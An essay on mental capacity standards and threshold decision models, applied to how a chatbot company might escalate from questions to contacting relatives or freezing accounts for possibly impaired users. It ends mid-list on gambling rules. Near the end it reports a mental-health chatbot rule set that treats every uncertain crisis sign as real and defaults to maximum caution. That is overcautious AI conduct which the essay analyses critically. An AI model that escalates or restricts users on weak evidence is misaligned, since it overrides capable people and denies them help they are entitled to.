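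The best-known defence came from Buchanan and Brock (1986), two philosophers who had worked on the Commission's report. In *Deciding for Others*, they argued that the standard should depend partly on how much harm or benefit a patient can expect from his choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* sets out the reasoning. A society that cared only about free choice would honour any choice a patient managed to express, without assessing his capacity. Since we do assess it, we must also care about his welfare. We draw the line between capacity and incapacity by balancing these two values, and the balance changes when one option puts his welfare in much greater danger.

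This is a good reason to protect people more when they are in more danger, but it is less clear that raising the standard of capacity is the right way to do it.

### Ability, evidence and effort

Supporters of a sliding scale agree that something should rise with risk, but they differ on what. Shipsides and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. They imagine two men, A and B, who are recovering from head injuries and want to put money into a risky investment. A would invest a tiny fraction of his savings, and B would invest nearly all of his. Suppose the injuries have affected both men in exactly the same way.

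- On a scale of ability, B must understand and weigh the facts better than A before he counts as capable.
- On a scale of evidence, both men need the same ability, but a judge wants more and clearer evidence that B has it.
- On a scale of effort, both men need the same ability, but the assessor spends more time on B and may bring in an expert.

The scales can be used together, and the President's Commission seems to have wanted both more ability and more scrutiny. But if the required ability rises, B can fail even when everybody knows exactly what he is able to do. Raising the required evidence can count against him only when there is doubt about his ability, and extra effort may resolve that doubt in his favour.

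### The patient who may agree but not refuse

Shipsides and colleagues describe a patient, E, who has a dangerous condition and whose doctors recommend a low-risk treatment, so agreeing is safe and refusing is dangerous. If E has only a rough grasp of what the doctors tell him, and riskier decisions require more ability, he may understand enough to agree but not enough to refuse. He would then have capacity while he says yes and lose it when he changes his mind, even though his mental abilities are the same.

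The philosopher Mark Wicclair thought this odd. E has to understand and weigh the consequences of both accepting and refusing treatment to choose between them, so either choice should require about the same ability. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, group decisions by the information a person must understand, and hold that a patient who is competent for one kind of decision may decide it either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school.

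Rob Lawlor, another philosopher, replies that a sliding scale only sets a higher pass mark for refusing, and doesn't imply that E's abilities change. He borrows an example from Ian Wilks, in which an acrobat of middling skill is competent to walk a tightrope above a safety net but not without one. Lawlor also cites a comedy sketch in which an inquisitor offers a choice between cake and death. Most of us would accept someone's choice of cake without question, but would want to know much more about anyone who chose death.

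Neil Pickering and colleagues think that risk-related standards of capacity make no sense. According to Pugh's *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* (2024), they object that Lawlor's examples build safety into the idea of capacity and so assume what he has to prove. Pugh largely agrees about Lawlor's acrobat. Not falling off is part of walking a tightrope well, but a person can decide for herself without choosing the safe option. For example, a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may fully understand that she will die.

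Defenders of the scale can answer that capacity is more than a measure of skill. If its purpose is to settle who decides, as Buchanan and Brock believe, the threshold can sensibly vary with the reasons for protecting someone. But on this view, "he lacks capacity" partly means "we should not let him do this", so a promise never to overrule a capable adult protects him much less than it seems to.

Mellgard and Gligorov also defend different standards for consent and refusal in some cases, but for a different reason. A patient who accepts dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys fail, has to understand what the treatment involves and what his life will be like, while one who refuses it has to understand how he will die. A man with dementia who has always wanted to live as long as possible can accept dialysis by applying that value. To refuse, he might have to revise it, which he may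 be unable to do. They conclude that the standard should rise with how difficult the decision is for the particular patient, not with how dangerous it is.

This explains some cases but not E's. To give informed consent, he must know what would happen without the treatment, which is most of what he would need to know to refuse. Mellgard and Gligorov are right that the danger of a decision is separate from its difficulty. A patient may easily understand that he will die without an appendectomy, but struggle to compare two chemotherapies when little depends on which he picks.

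It is hard to tell whether assessors in practice respond to how difficult a decision is or to how risky it is. In a study that Mellgard and Gligorov discuss, Scott Kim and colleagues assessed people with Alzheimer's disease. About 55 per cent had the capacity to appoint someone to decide for them, and about 38 per cent could consent to a randomised trial. Only 4 per cent could consent to a trial in which some patients would have sham surgery. The last decision may have been harder to understand, or the assessors may have applied a stricter test because it was more dangerous.

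### Who defines harm?

Elyn Saks, a legal scholar, objects that a sliding scale makes bad decisions harder to take and lets the assessor decide which decisions are bad. The Jehovah's Witness's doctor thinks refusing blood is more dangerous because it may kill her, but she may think accepting it is worse because it would break God's law. She would need more ability to refuse blood if the scale followed her doctor's values, but more ability to accept it if the scale followed her own.

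One reply is that the scale could apply only to the worst harms, since people agree about those. Saks later moved some way towards this view. In a paper with Dilip Jeste, she allowed a variable standard for "extremely consequential" decisions, though she still thought this standard made the evaluator a judge of good and bad choices. That worry remains in the case of the Witness, who agrees with her doctor that death is very bad but disagrees about whether it is the worst thing that could happen to her.

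Another reply is to measure harm by the patient's own values. That works for the Witness, whose faith is stable, but less well when an illness may have changed what someone wants. The man who tells a chatbot about his mission may believe that giving up his savings is the best thing he has ever done. Judged by his present values, he is in no danger, but those values may be a symptom if he is manic.

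### One standard, better evidence

Shipsides and colleagues report that J. DeMarco defends a scale of evidence, in which the ability a patient needs stays fixed but doctors ask for clearer evidence of it when more is at risk. This avoids the odd claim that E's capacity disappears when he changes his mind. The doctors say only that they are not yet sure enough of it to act on a fatal refusal. E may see no improvement, because they would still accept his consent and question his refusal on the same facts.

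Wilks doubts that there is a real difference between lowering a standard and testing for it less carefully. He argues that a teacher who sets an easier exam lowers the standard her students have to meet, whatever she calls it. Pugh replies that a student can pass an easy exam without having learned the subject. The teacher who passes him is then mistaken about him, which is possible only if the standard is separate from the test. The distinction matters because an assessor can wrongly find that a person has capacity or wrongly find that he lacks it, and either mistake does harm.

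The philosopher Thomas Douglas argued that doctors should set a more demanding test of capacity when a patient refuses a good treatment than when he accepts it. If they wrongly judge that he has capacity and he accepts, he still gets the treatment, but if they make the same mistake when he refuses, he may die. They therefore have more reason to avoid the mistake when he refuses.

Pugh objects that this argument covers only one of two possible mistakes, wrongly judging that a patient has capacity. If doctors wrongly judge that a patient lacks capacity, they may operate on a man who understood the operation and refused it. That mistake also becomes more serious as the decision becomes more important. A stricter test reduces the first mistake only by producing more of the second.

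Under his alternative, which he calls the "quality of evidence" view, the required ability stays the same, but the investigation should be more thorough when the stakes are high. He adapts an example from official guidance on English law. Elliot has agreed, after long talks with his daughter, to move into a care home. He then breaks his leg and tells hospital staff that he won't go back. The nurses think he is confused and depressed, and that he doesn't see the risks of living at home. Better evidence can correct a mistake in either direction. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might find that he isn't depressed, which would save him from a wrong finding of incapacity. His daughter might say that he is contradicting everything he told her, which would give the staff a reason to talk to him again before they act on his refusal.

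This is closer to a scale of effort than to DeMarco's scale, because Pugh doesn't require E to prove his capacity with greater certainty. Pugh also explains why doctors shouldn't investigate everyone so closely. An assessment takes up the doctor's time and the patient's, can distress the patient, and may lead him to doubt his own judgement.

I think Pugh's view is the most attractive of these, but doctors have to stop investigating at some point, and sometimes they are still unsure. Daniel Marson and colleagues, whose study Mellgard and Gligorov cite, found that doctors agreed about capacity in only 56 per cent of cases of mild Alzheimer's disease, compared with 98 per cent for healthy people. If E's doctors have asked every question they can and still disagree, Pugh's advice to gather better evidence doesn't help them decide whether to treat him. They need to know what they must be sure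 of and how sure they must be.

### The law of England and Wales

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 answers part of this for England and Wales. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of four things:

1. understand the relevant information
2. retain it
3. use or weigh it in deciding
4. communicate the decision

Some critics rely on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities to reject all capacity tests, but the Act keeps its test. Shipsides and colleagues point out that at least the first three abilities come in degrees, but the answer to whether a person has capacity must still be yes or no.

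In court, whoever claims that someone lacks capacity has to prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Under the Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely" because his decision is unwise. Shipsides and colleagues stress the word "merely". An assessor can't infer incapacity from an unwise choice alone, but she may consider what may happen as a result.

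Before the Act, English judges openly favoured a sliding scale. Lord Donaldson said in *Re T* (1992) that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required", and Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss said much the same in *Re MB* (1997). The Law Commission, the public body whose proposals led to the Act, endorsed Lord Donaldson's idea in a 1993 consultation paper. But in a second paper that year it changed its mind, saying it had "some difficulty" with the notion of a greater capacity. It thought a broad understanding should be enough for any decision, although some decisions involve more information than others.

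The Law Commission accepted that the evidence should be stronger when the consequences are graver. Some people had urged it to adopt an intermediate standard of proof, above the balance of probabilities but below the criminal standard. It thought this unnecessary because, as it understood the law, the ordinary civil standard already required stronger evidence in such cases.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, ended that understanding in *Re B* (2008), a case about taking a child from its parents. Lady Hale announced "loud and clear" that the standard was the simple balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation or the consequences. She reasoned that care proceedings exist to protect children, not to punish anyone, so a criminal standard was out of place. Lord Hoffmann went further and said there was only one civil standard of proof. The Mental Capacity Act uses that standard,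 so Shipsides and colleagues conclude that courts can't use a sliding scale of evidence to decide capacity. The Court of Protection, which hears these cases, has followed *Re B*, for example in a 2020 ruling.

### How the Act still allows for risk

Although this seems to leave no room for risk, Shipsides and colleagues identify three ways it can still matter. The most original concerns what a person has to understand. Under the Act, relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another, or of failing to decide. Investor A needs to know that he may end up slightly poorer, while B needs to know what care he will need in future, what it will cost, and that he may lose the money for it. So a court could apply the same legal standard to two men with identical abilities and find that A has capacity but B doesn't.

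This approach also applies the same test whether E wants to accept or refuse. He has to understand the consequences of each choice, and he either has the capacity to make the decision or doesn't. This meets Wicclair's objection. The authors believe it also meets Saks's, because the assessor asks whether E understands the consequences, not whether they are harmful.

They acknowledge a weakness, which is that the Act's test becomes stricter in this way only when a dangerous decision is also complicated. The appendectomy in Mellgard and Gligorov's example is dangerous to refuse but simple to understand. The warning that a large bank transfer may be impossible to reverse is also simple, and a man in a manic state could repeat it word for word. The Act also requires him to use and weigh the information, and the doubt would be about whether he could do so.

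The stakes can also affect how much effort goes into an assessment. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), a man who showed symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and his doctors took the refusals at face value. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to life. It said that the doctors should have settled whether his refusals were valid before relying on them, but it didn't say that he needed more ability than other patients. In *Traskunova v Russia* (2022), a patient who had agreed to join a second clinical trial later died. Her mental illness had worsened during the first trial, and the court found no evidence that her doctors had checked her capacity before enrolling her in the second.

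The Russian case shows that a scale of effort need not single out people who disagree with their doctors, though in practice it often will. *Capacity and Voluntariness* observes that doctors seldom question the capacity of a coherent adult who follows their advice. Saks's question therefore still applies, in a milder form, because somebody has to judge which decisions are dangerous enough to deserve a close look. If that judgement is wrong, the patient faces an unwelcome interview but may still get to make the decision himself.

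The last place where the stakes can matter is the Act's protection for people who never go to court, such as nurses and relatives. The Act shields them from liability for care or treatment if they have taken reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity, and reasonably believe that he does and that they are acting in his best interests. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. Shipsides and colleagues argue that when a life is at risk and there is little time to investigate, fairly weak grounds will be enough for a carer to act, but she will need stronger grounds for thinking that he has capacity before she stands back and lets him come to serious harm.

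### Who must prove what?

The claim that graver consequences call for more proof has two conflicting meanings. It can mean that a patient who makes a dangerous choice needs stronger proof that he has capacity, which makes it easier to intervene, or that anyone who wants to impose a grave intervention needs stronger proof that the patient lacks capacity, which makes it harder. Shipsides and colleagues use the term "risk-evidence" scale for both. They define it by the evidence needed to find someone incapable, but in their example the judge wants more evidence before finding someone capable.

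| Rule | Who must show what | Effect of higher stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeMarco's scale of evidence | Doctors need evidence that the patient has capacity before they accept his choice | More proof of capacity, so intervention is easier |
| The Law Commission's view in 1993 | Whoever claims incapacity must prove it | More proof of incapacity, so intervention is harder |
| English courts since *Re B* | Whoever claims incapacity must prove it | No change in the standard of proof |
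| Carers acting outside court | The carer must reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity | Weaker grounds may be enough in an emergency, so intervention is easier |

Both meanings apply to E, because his refusal may kill him and treating him by force would be a grave intrusion. Suppose that after a thorough assessment his doctors think it 60 per cent likely that he has capacity. If a fatal refusal requires 90 per cent certainty that he has capacity, his refusal doesn't count and they treat him. If forced treatment requires 90 per cent certainty that he lacks it, they must accept his refusal, since they put that chance at only 40 per cent. The two rules give opposite answers whenever the chance that he has capacity lies between 10 and 90 per cent. The English court rule also requires them to accept his refusal here, but only because the chance that he lacks capacity is below 50 per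 cent.

Each rule guards against a different mistake, so we can't decide which is right by appealing to caution. We have to compare the harm of leaving an impaired person alone with the harm of overriding a well one, and a formula can make that comparison exact.

The conflict is much less serious on the lower rungs of a ladder, where the responses are mild. A chatbot needs no proof that the man on his mission is ill before it asks where his savings are going. But if the company makes him prove that he is well to avoid having his account locked, he may have no way to do it in a conversation. A man in a manic state can say convincingly that he has never felt better, while a healthy one may be too offended to answer. If the company has to show that he is ill, it will rarely have enough evidence to lock anyone out, and it will sometimes leave a sick man free to ruin himself. The burden should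 still be on the company for a response that severe, because it wants to intervene and he can't easily disprove a suspicion he may not know about.

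## How much evidence should each step require?

Patient E's doctors can't agree whether he has capacity, and they need to know how sure they must be before they override his refusal. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a general answer to this kind of problem in 1975, and extended it to diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They argued that the evidence a doctor needs depends on how much good the treatment does if the patient is ill and how much harm it does if he is not. By the same reasoning, each rung of a ladder has an action threshold, the probability of impairment above which that response has a better expected result than the next milder one.

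### Deriving the thresholds

A sore throat is the example that Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, use to explain the model. An antibiotic helps a patient who has a streptococcal infection and exposes anyone else to side effects for nothing. Call the benefit to an ill patient B, the cost to a well one C, and the probability that he is ill p. The expected value of treating him is

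pB − (1 − p)C

and the value of not treating him is zero. Treatment is therefore the better choice when p is above C/(B + C). If the benefit is nine times the cost, the threshold is 10 per cent, so the doctor should often treat a patient who is probably well.

In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) define B as the difference between an ill patient's outcome with treatment and his outcome without it, so B already includes any harm the treatment does him.

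On a ladder, the choice is usually between a milder response i and a stronger response j. Moving from i to j gains Bj − Bi if the person is impaired and loses Cj − Ci if he is not. The stronger response is better when p is above

(Cj − Ci) / ((Bj − Bi) + (Cj − Ci))

Suppose the man who wants to move his savings once named his sister as someone the chatbot company may contact, and his bank will freeze his account if the company asks. The values of B and C below are invented and in arbitrary units. Multiplying them all by the same number would not change the thresholds.

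| Response | B | C | Best above | Value at p = 0.4 | Value at p = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a question | 2 | 0.1 | 4.8% | 0.74 | 1.16 |
| Alert the nominated contact | 6 | 2 | 32% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Compulsory measure (freeze the account) | 10 | 12 | 71% | −3.2 | 1.2 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when the probability that he is impaired is above 0.1/2.1, or 4.8 per cent. Alerting his sister adds 4 to the benefit and 1.9 to the harm, so its threshold is 1.9/5.9, or 32 per cent. Freezing the account adds another 4 to the benefit but 10 to the harm, so its threshold is 10/14, or 71 per cent.

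If the company could only freeze the account or do nothing, its single threshold would be 12/22, or about 55 per cent. At a probability of 40 per cent it would do nothing, although alerting the sister would be worth 1.2. At 60 per cent it would freeze the account, which is worth 1.2, when alerting the sister would be worth 2.8. Asking a simple question would be worth almost as much as the freeze. The single threshold leads to the same response as the ladder only below 4.8 per cent and above 71 per cent.

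Adding a rung doesn't always help. Suppose the company considers a step between asking a question and alerting the sister, in which it ends the conversation for the evening and shows a helpline number, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. This step is better than the question only when the probability of impairment is above 47 per cent, but alerting the sister is better than this step above 25 per cent, so it is never the best choice. The company could get the same average benefit of 3, at an average cost of less than 0.6, by asking three users out of four a question and alerting the fourth user's contact. A new rung is worth adding only if the thresholds still rise from each step to the next.

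Researchers have given AI systems thresholds of this kind. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies when a language model should act and when it should escalate a decision. A cost ratio of four sets the threshold at 75 per cent, and the tested models only partly followed it.

### Higher stakes and greater intrusion

In the formula, graver consequences can either lower or raise the proof of incapacity required. When leaving an impaired person alone would do more harm, B is larger and the threshold falls. The threshold rises with C, which is larger when overriding a well person would do more harm.

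If the man is about to send away everything he owns, alerting his sister might add 10 to the benefit instead of 4, and the threshold would fall from 32 to 16 per cent. If he is moving £200, it might add only 0.5, and the threshold would rise to 79 per cent. If he is moving the original sum but has since fallen out with his sister and would hate her to know, the extra harm of calling her might rise from 1.9 to 8, and the threshold would be 67 per cent.

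B and C are both large in E's case, but doubling both would leave the threshold unchanged. His doctors put the chance that he lacks capacity at 40 per cent, so the formula favours treating him only if B, the benefit of treatment if he lacks capacity, is more than one and a half times C, the harm of forcing it on him if he has capacity. The two rules requiring 90 per cent certainty were each based on only one side of this comparison. Like a scale of evidence, the formula changes how sure his doctors must be that he lacks capacity, not how much ability he needs to have it.

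### Asking before acting

Pauker and Kassirer (1980) describe two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test before deciding whether to treat. If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, she neither tests nor treats. If it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, she treats without testing. Between the two, she orders the test and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

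A chatbot can easily test for impairment by asking a question. Suppose that 80 per cent of impaired users and 8 per cent of well users give a worrying answer when asked where their money is going. If the probability that the man is impaired is 40 per cent, alerting his sister immediately is worth 1.2. Asking him first, and alerting her only if his answer is worrying, is worth about 1.9, because it spares most well users the alert and still leads to one for most impaired users. Leaving the freeze aside, alerting her without asking first is better only when the probability is above about 69 per cent. The 32 per cent threshold applies when the company has to act on what it already knows.

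This calculation assumes that the chatbot can wait for an answer without causing harm, which may not be true in an emergency. The system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) includes a check after it detects a sign of risk and before it escalates. In the same paper, a response also counted as a fault if it showed more urgency or restriction than the message warranted.

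Questions also bring out facts that people don't volunteer. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, computer models used what adults had written to estimate how much support they needed, and the estimates improved significantly when researchers added an explicit question about suicidality. Part of the improvement came from the study's design, because therapists judged each person's need immediately after assessing suicidality.

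A harm of 0.1 for asking a question seems roughly right, even on this sensitive subject. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress, and that 17 of 20 people with bipolar disorder in one study did not find the discussion distressing. But the harm isn't zero. In *Women’s awareness of perinatal mental health conditions*, a study in two regions of India, a minority of women objected to such questions, and some thought they could cause distress at a sensitive time.

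### Why most flags are wrong

The thresholds are useful only if the estimate of p is sound, and ignoring the base rate, the share of all users who are impaired, can easily make that estimate far too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This figure measures worrying conversations rather than impairment, but it can serve as an example.

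Suppose 0.15 per cent of a company's users are impaired, and the company runs a detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent (it flags 90 per cent of impaired users) and a specificity of 99 per cent (it leaves 99 per cent of other users unflagged). Among 100,000 users, the detector flags 135 of the 150 who are impaired and about 1,000 of the 99,850 who are not. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are impaired, is therefore about 12 per cent. That is enough to justify asking a question but well below the 32 per cent needed to alert anyone.

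If the chatbot asks all the flagged users the same question as before, 108 impaired users and about 80 well ones give a worrying answer. An impaired person is ten times as likely as a well one to give this answer, so it raises the probability of impairment from 12 to about 57 per cent. The company should then alert the user's nominated contact, which is worth about 2.6. A company with a single threshold of 55 per cent would freeze the account instead, which is worth about 0.6. For users who give a reassuring answer, the probability falls to about 3 per cent, and the chatbot should go back to helping them as usual.

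Asking users first means that more impaired users get no further help. The detector missed 15 and another 27 gave reassuring answers, so 42 of the 150 go without it. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* found the same trade-off in an emergency department serving American Indian communities. Staff screening had a positive predictive value of 2.2 per cent. Also requiring a flag from an algorithm raised that to 5.0 per cent, but reduced the share of at-risk patients identified from 17.8 to 12.9 per cent.

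An answer is strong evidence of impairment if an impaired person is ten times as likely to give it as an unimpaired person. Sessums and Zembrzuska (2011), in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, reviewed 43 studies and judged the Aid to Capacity Evaluation to be the best available instrument for doctors. Patients who lack capacity are 8.5 times as likely to get a bad result on it as patients who have capacity. The answer to a single question from a chatbot would probably be weaker evidence. If an impaired user were only three times as likely to give a worrying answer, that answer would raise the probability of impairment from 12 per cent to about 29 per cent, still too low to justify alerting the sister.

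The ratio also has to hold among the people the detector has flagged. A missionary might set off the detector by talking about being chosen. When the chatbot then asks about his money, he may well say that God will provide. That answer may be rare among unimpaired users in general but common among those the detector has flagged. If so, it adds little evidence of impairment beyond the flag itself.

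Base rates vary widely between settings. Sessums and Zembrzuska's review found that 2.8 per cent of healthy older people lacked capacity, compared with 26 per cent of medical inpatients. The same bad result on the Aid to Capacity Evaluation therefore implies about a 20 per cent probability of incapacity for a healthy older person and 75 per cent for an inpatient. For the man on his mission, 0.07 per cent might be a better base rate than 0.15 per cent, since OpenAI estimates that this share of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A flag from the same detector would then be right only about 6 per cent of the time, which is barely enough to justify asking him a question.

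Real detectors may also be much worse than this one. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm. In the pooled results, the algorithms were 6.5 to 9.9 times as likely to flag someone who later had one of these outcomes as someone who did not, compared with 90 times for the invented detector. At a base rate of 0.15 per cent, even a ratio of 10 gives a positive predictive value of only 1.5 per cent. The researchers concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm. Predicting what someone will do over months is probably harder than noticing that they are unwell tonight, so a chatbot's detector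 might do better, but a company would have to show that it does.

### Repeated checks and step-down

A company has good reason to check more than once, because signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages, as OpenAI noted in 2026. But each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, a detector with 99 per cent specificity has a 1 per cent chance of flagging a well user on one evening and nearly a 10 per cent chance of doing so at least once over ten evenings. Among 100,000 users, it would flag about 9,500 well people over the ten evenings, along with almost all of the 150 impaired ones. Only about 1.5 per cent of the people flagged would be impaired, which is too few to justify even asking them a question.

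A detector's errors are not independent, because whatever misled it on Monday is usually still there on Tuesday. A missionary or a horror novelist who is perfectly well may set it off every night. *SLIP & ETHICS* (2026) describes a graduated scheme for AI companions that moves a user to a "hard" intervention after three consecutive days at the "soft" level or above. This rule would catch a user whose illness is getting worse, but it would also treat the same mistake made three times as strong evidence. It would be better to keep a single estimate of how likely the user is to be impaired, raise it only for the new information a repeated sign adds, and lower it when the user has an uneventful evening or gives a good explanation.

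When the estimate falls, the company needs a rule for step-down, the return to a less intrusive response. The threshold should differ from the one for stepping up, because part of the harm has already been done. Suppose that 4 of the 10 units of extra harm from freezing a well man's account occur on the first day, when his card is refused in a shop and he learns what has happened. Keeping the freeze then does him only the other 6 units of harm. If it would still bring an impaired man the full extra benefit of 4, the company should keep it until the probability that the man is impaired drops below 6/10, or 60 per cent. With thresholds of 71 per cent for freezing the account and 60 per cent for unfreezing it, a small fluctuation in the estimate no longer makes the company do both.

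The threshold for stepping down can also be higher than the one for stepping up. If the deadline for the transfer has passed, continuing the freeze may bring an impaired man only 2 units of extra benefit, and the threshold becomes 6/8, or 75 per cent. The company should then lift the freeze if the probability that he is impaired is 73 per cent, even though it would have been right to impose one at the same probability a few days earlier.

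*SLIP & ETHICS* has a simpler step-down rule. If a user has recently had a hard intervention and now shows no signs of trouble, the system uses a soft one before it stops intervening. This is sensible if the soft step is something like a friendly question, but the company also needs to decide when that step ends.

### How sure must a court be?

Courts also set thresholds for locking people up, but they state them in words rather than numbers. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much evidence a state needs to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Texas had already committed Frank Addington indefinitely three times when police arrested him in 1975 for threatening his mother, who asked for him to be committed again. He admitted that he was mentally ill but argued that there was no substantial basis for calling him dangerous. His lawyers wanted the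 state to meet the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court had required only a preponderance of the evidence, the American term for the balance of probabilities.

The Court said that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. The parties share that risk roughly equally in an ordinary dispute about money, while society takes almost all of it in a criminal trial. The "clear and convincing" standard falls between these two, and the Court held that the Constitution requires at least that much evidence for indefinite commitment.

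The same point follows from the formula, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad. The Court gave no percentages, but a threshold of 75 per cent would imply that wrongly confining a well person is three times as bad as wrongly releasing an ill one, and a threshold of 95 per cent would imply that it is 19 times as bad.

A preponderance was too weak, the Court reasoned, because the person confined has more to lose from a mistake than the state does. It also feared that a jury might commit somebody over a few isolated instances of odd behaviour, which everyone shows at some time. It had three main reasons for not going as far as the criminal standard:

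- An ill person who goes without care also suffers, so releasing him is not a harmless mistake.
- Doctors, relatives and friends will see the patient regularly and can get a wrongful commitment corrected.
- Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove illness and danger beyond a reasonable doubt.

The first two fit the formula, since one raises B and the other lowers C, but the third doesn't. If the stakes justify a threshold of 95 per cent and the evidence never supports a probability above 80 per cent, nobody should be committed under the formula. *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and the legislature.

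The second reason matters most for a chatbot company. Professionals on a ward may notice that a patient is well, but nobody visits a man whose account a company has frozen. Unless he can reach someone who can quickly reverse the decision, C is higher and the company needs stronger evidence.

In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a mere preponderance of the evidence as enough to confine people acquitted because of insanity. The Court noted that a criminal court had already found beyond a reasonable doubt that they had committed a criminal act, and that they would each get a hearing within 50 days and could win release if they had recovered. Early review can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence, if the review is genuine.

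English courts, by contrast, decide incapacity on the balance of probabilities, whatever the consequences. This standard is less lax than it sounds because, even after a finding of incapacity, somebody must still show that a particular treatment is in the person's best interests.

### Rights as costs

The formula treats the loss of a well man's freedom as a harm that a large enough benefit to other people can outweigh. Many people think rights can't be outweighed this way. If he is thinking clearly, he is entitled to move his own money, even if freezing accounts like his does more good than harm on average. Raising C doesn't meet the objection, because a large enough benefit can still outweigh any finite C.

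Most defenders of a right to make one's own decisions think it depends on being able to make them, so they must still say how sure the company has to be that a person is impaired before it overrides him. Requiring complete certainty would mean protecting no one. The Court in *Addington* treated liberty as a constitutional right and still had to choose a standard of proof. It noted that even criminal trials don't take every conceivable step to avoid convicting an innocent person.

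Rights can also limit which responses the company considers. It might decide never to contact somebody the user hasn't named, however likely it is that the user is impaired, and then use the thresholds to choose among the remaining responses. The objection is weak when the response is only to ask the user a question, because that takes no decision away from him.

### Whose values?

A threshold is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to choose B and C. According to *The threshold model revisited*, the original model did not explicitly account for the decision-maker's values. Tsalatsanis and colleagues argue that a doctor's threshold also reflects how much she would regret failing to treat an ill patient compared with harming a well one. This balance of regret varies between doctors, so two doctors with the same evidence can reasonably act differently.

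Djulbegovic and colleagues surveyed 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, about patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. Fewer participants chose to treat as the benefit of treatment fell relative to its harm, which is what the formula predicts. Yet even after the researchers told them the threshold, a model that combined calculation with regret and intuition explained their choices better than a model based on calculation alone.

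A company that worries most about lawsuits may underestimate the harm to well users. If it estimated that harm at a fifth of its true value, it would freeze accounts when the probability of impairment exceeded 33 per cent instead of 71, and it could use the same formula to defend the lower threshold.

As a safeguard, the company can check whether a decision would change under different values. If we halve all the costs in the table, the thresholds for the three responses become 2.4, 19 and 56 per cent. If we double them, they become 9, 49 and 83 per cent. A flag that is right 12 per cent of the time justifies only a question in every case. At 57 per cent, alerting the contact is best with the original or doubled costs, but the freeze is slightly better with halved costs. The choice then depends on the company's values, so it should be able to explain them to the people affected.

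A chatbot company could also let users decide, while they are well, whom it may contact and when. Someone who has been through a manic episode may want his sister to know at the first sign of another, while another user may want nobody told. *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* also uses the patient's judgment, combining the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease with the patient's own valuation of his current health.

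### Tiny chances of vast harm

If B is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero. For somebody who values saving a life at a million units and keeps the harm of a compulsory measure at 12, the threshold is about 0.001 per cent. Spittal and colleagues use a figure of 0.01 per cent for the share of the general population who die by suicide in a year, so these values would justify compulsory measures against everybody.

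The main mistake is to treat the size of the harm as the benefit of the response. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) adds to Pauker and Kassirer's model the risk that a treatment fails. If a compulsory measure would prevent only one in a thousand of these deaths, B is 1,000 and the threshold is 1.2 per cent. The benefit should also be measured against the next milder response. If alerting a contact would prevent nearly as many deaths, compulsion adds little benefit and its threshold may be high again. C can also include unlikely disasters, since ill people may stop confiding in a chatbot that they expect to report them.

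These corrections weaken the objection but don't remove it. Somebody can always imagine a worse harm, and nobody can estimate very small probabilities well enough to contradict them. The formula doesn't guard against this, so a company has to add a safeguard. It could require substantial evidence about the particular person before using its most intrusive responses, however bad the possible outcome.

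The opposite policy is already in use in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), whose rules for mental-health chatbots treat an uncertain sign of crisis as a real one. This policy had the largest drawback the paper reports, and the paper has no evidence either way on whether it catches crises that the alternatives would miss. The paper's authors asked the clinicians they worked with to choose among three options, and maximum caution was the default if nobody answered.

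## How do gambling operators, banks and cars respond to signs of impairment?

Online gambling companies in Great Britain, stockbrokers in the United States and carmakers in Europe already work under rules about people who may be unable to look after themselves. These rules rely on lists of warning signs, sums of money, what a firm "reasonably" believes, or how many seconds a driver has looked away from the road, and none specifies a probability of impairment. A scheme based on money or seconds may respond only to how much is at risk, not to stronger evidence of impairment.

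### The gambling ladder

The Gambling Commission licenses gambling companies in Great Britain. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* is a condition of most online licences, so a company that breaks it risks a fine, prosecution or the loss of its licence. From the day a customer opens an account, the company must watch for at least seven kinds of sign:

- how much he spends
- patterns in his spending
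- how long he gambles
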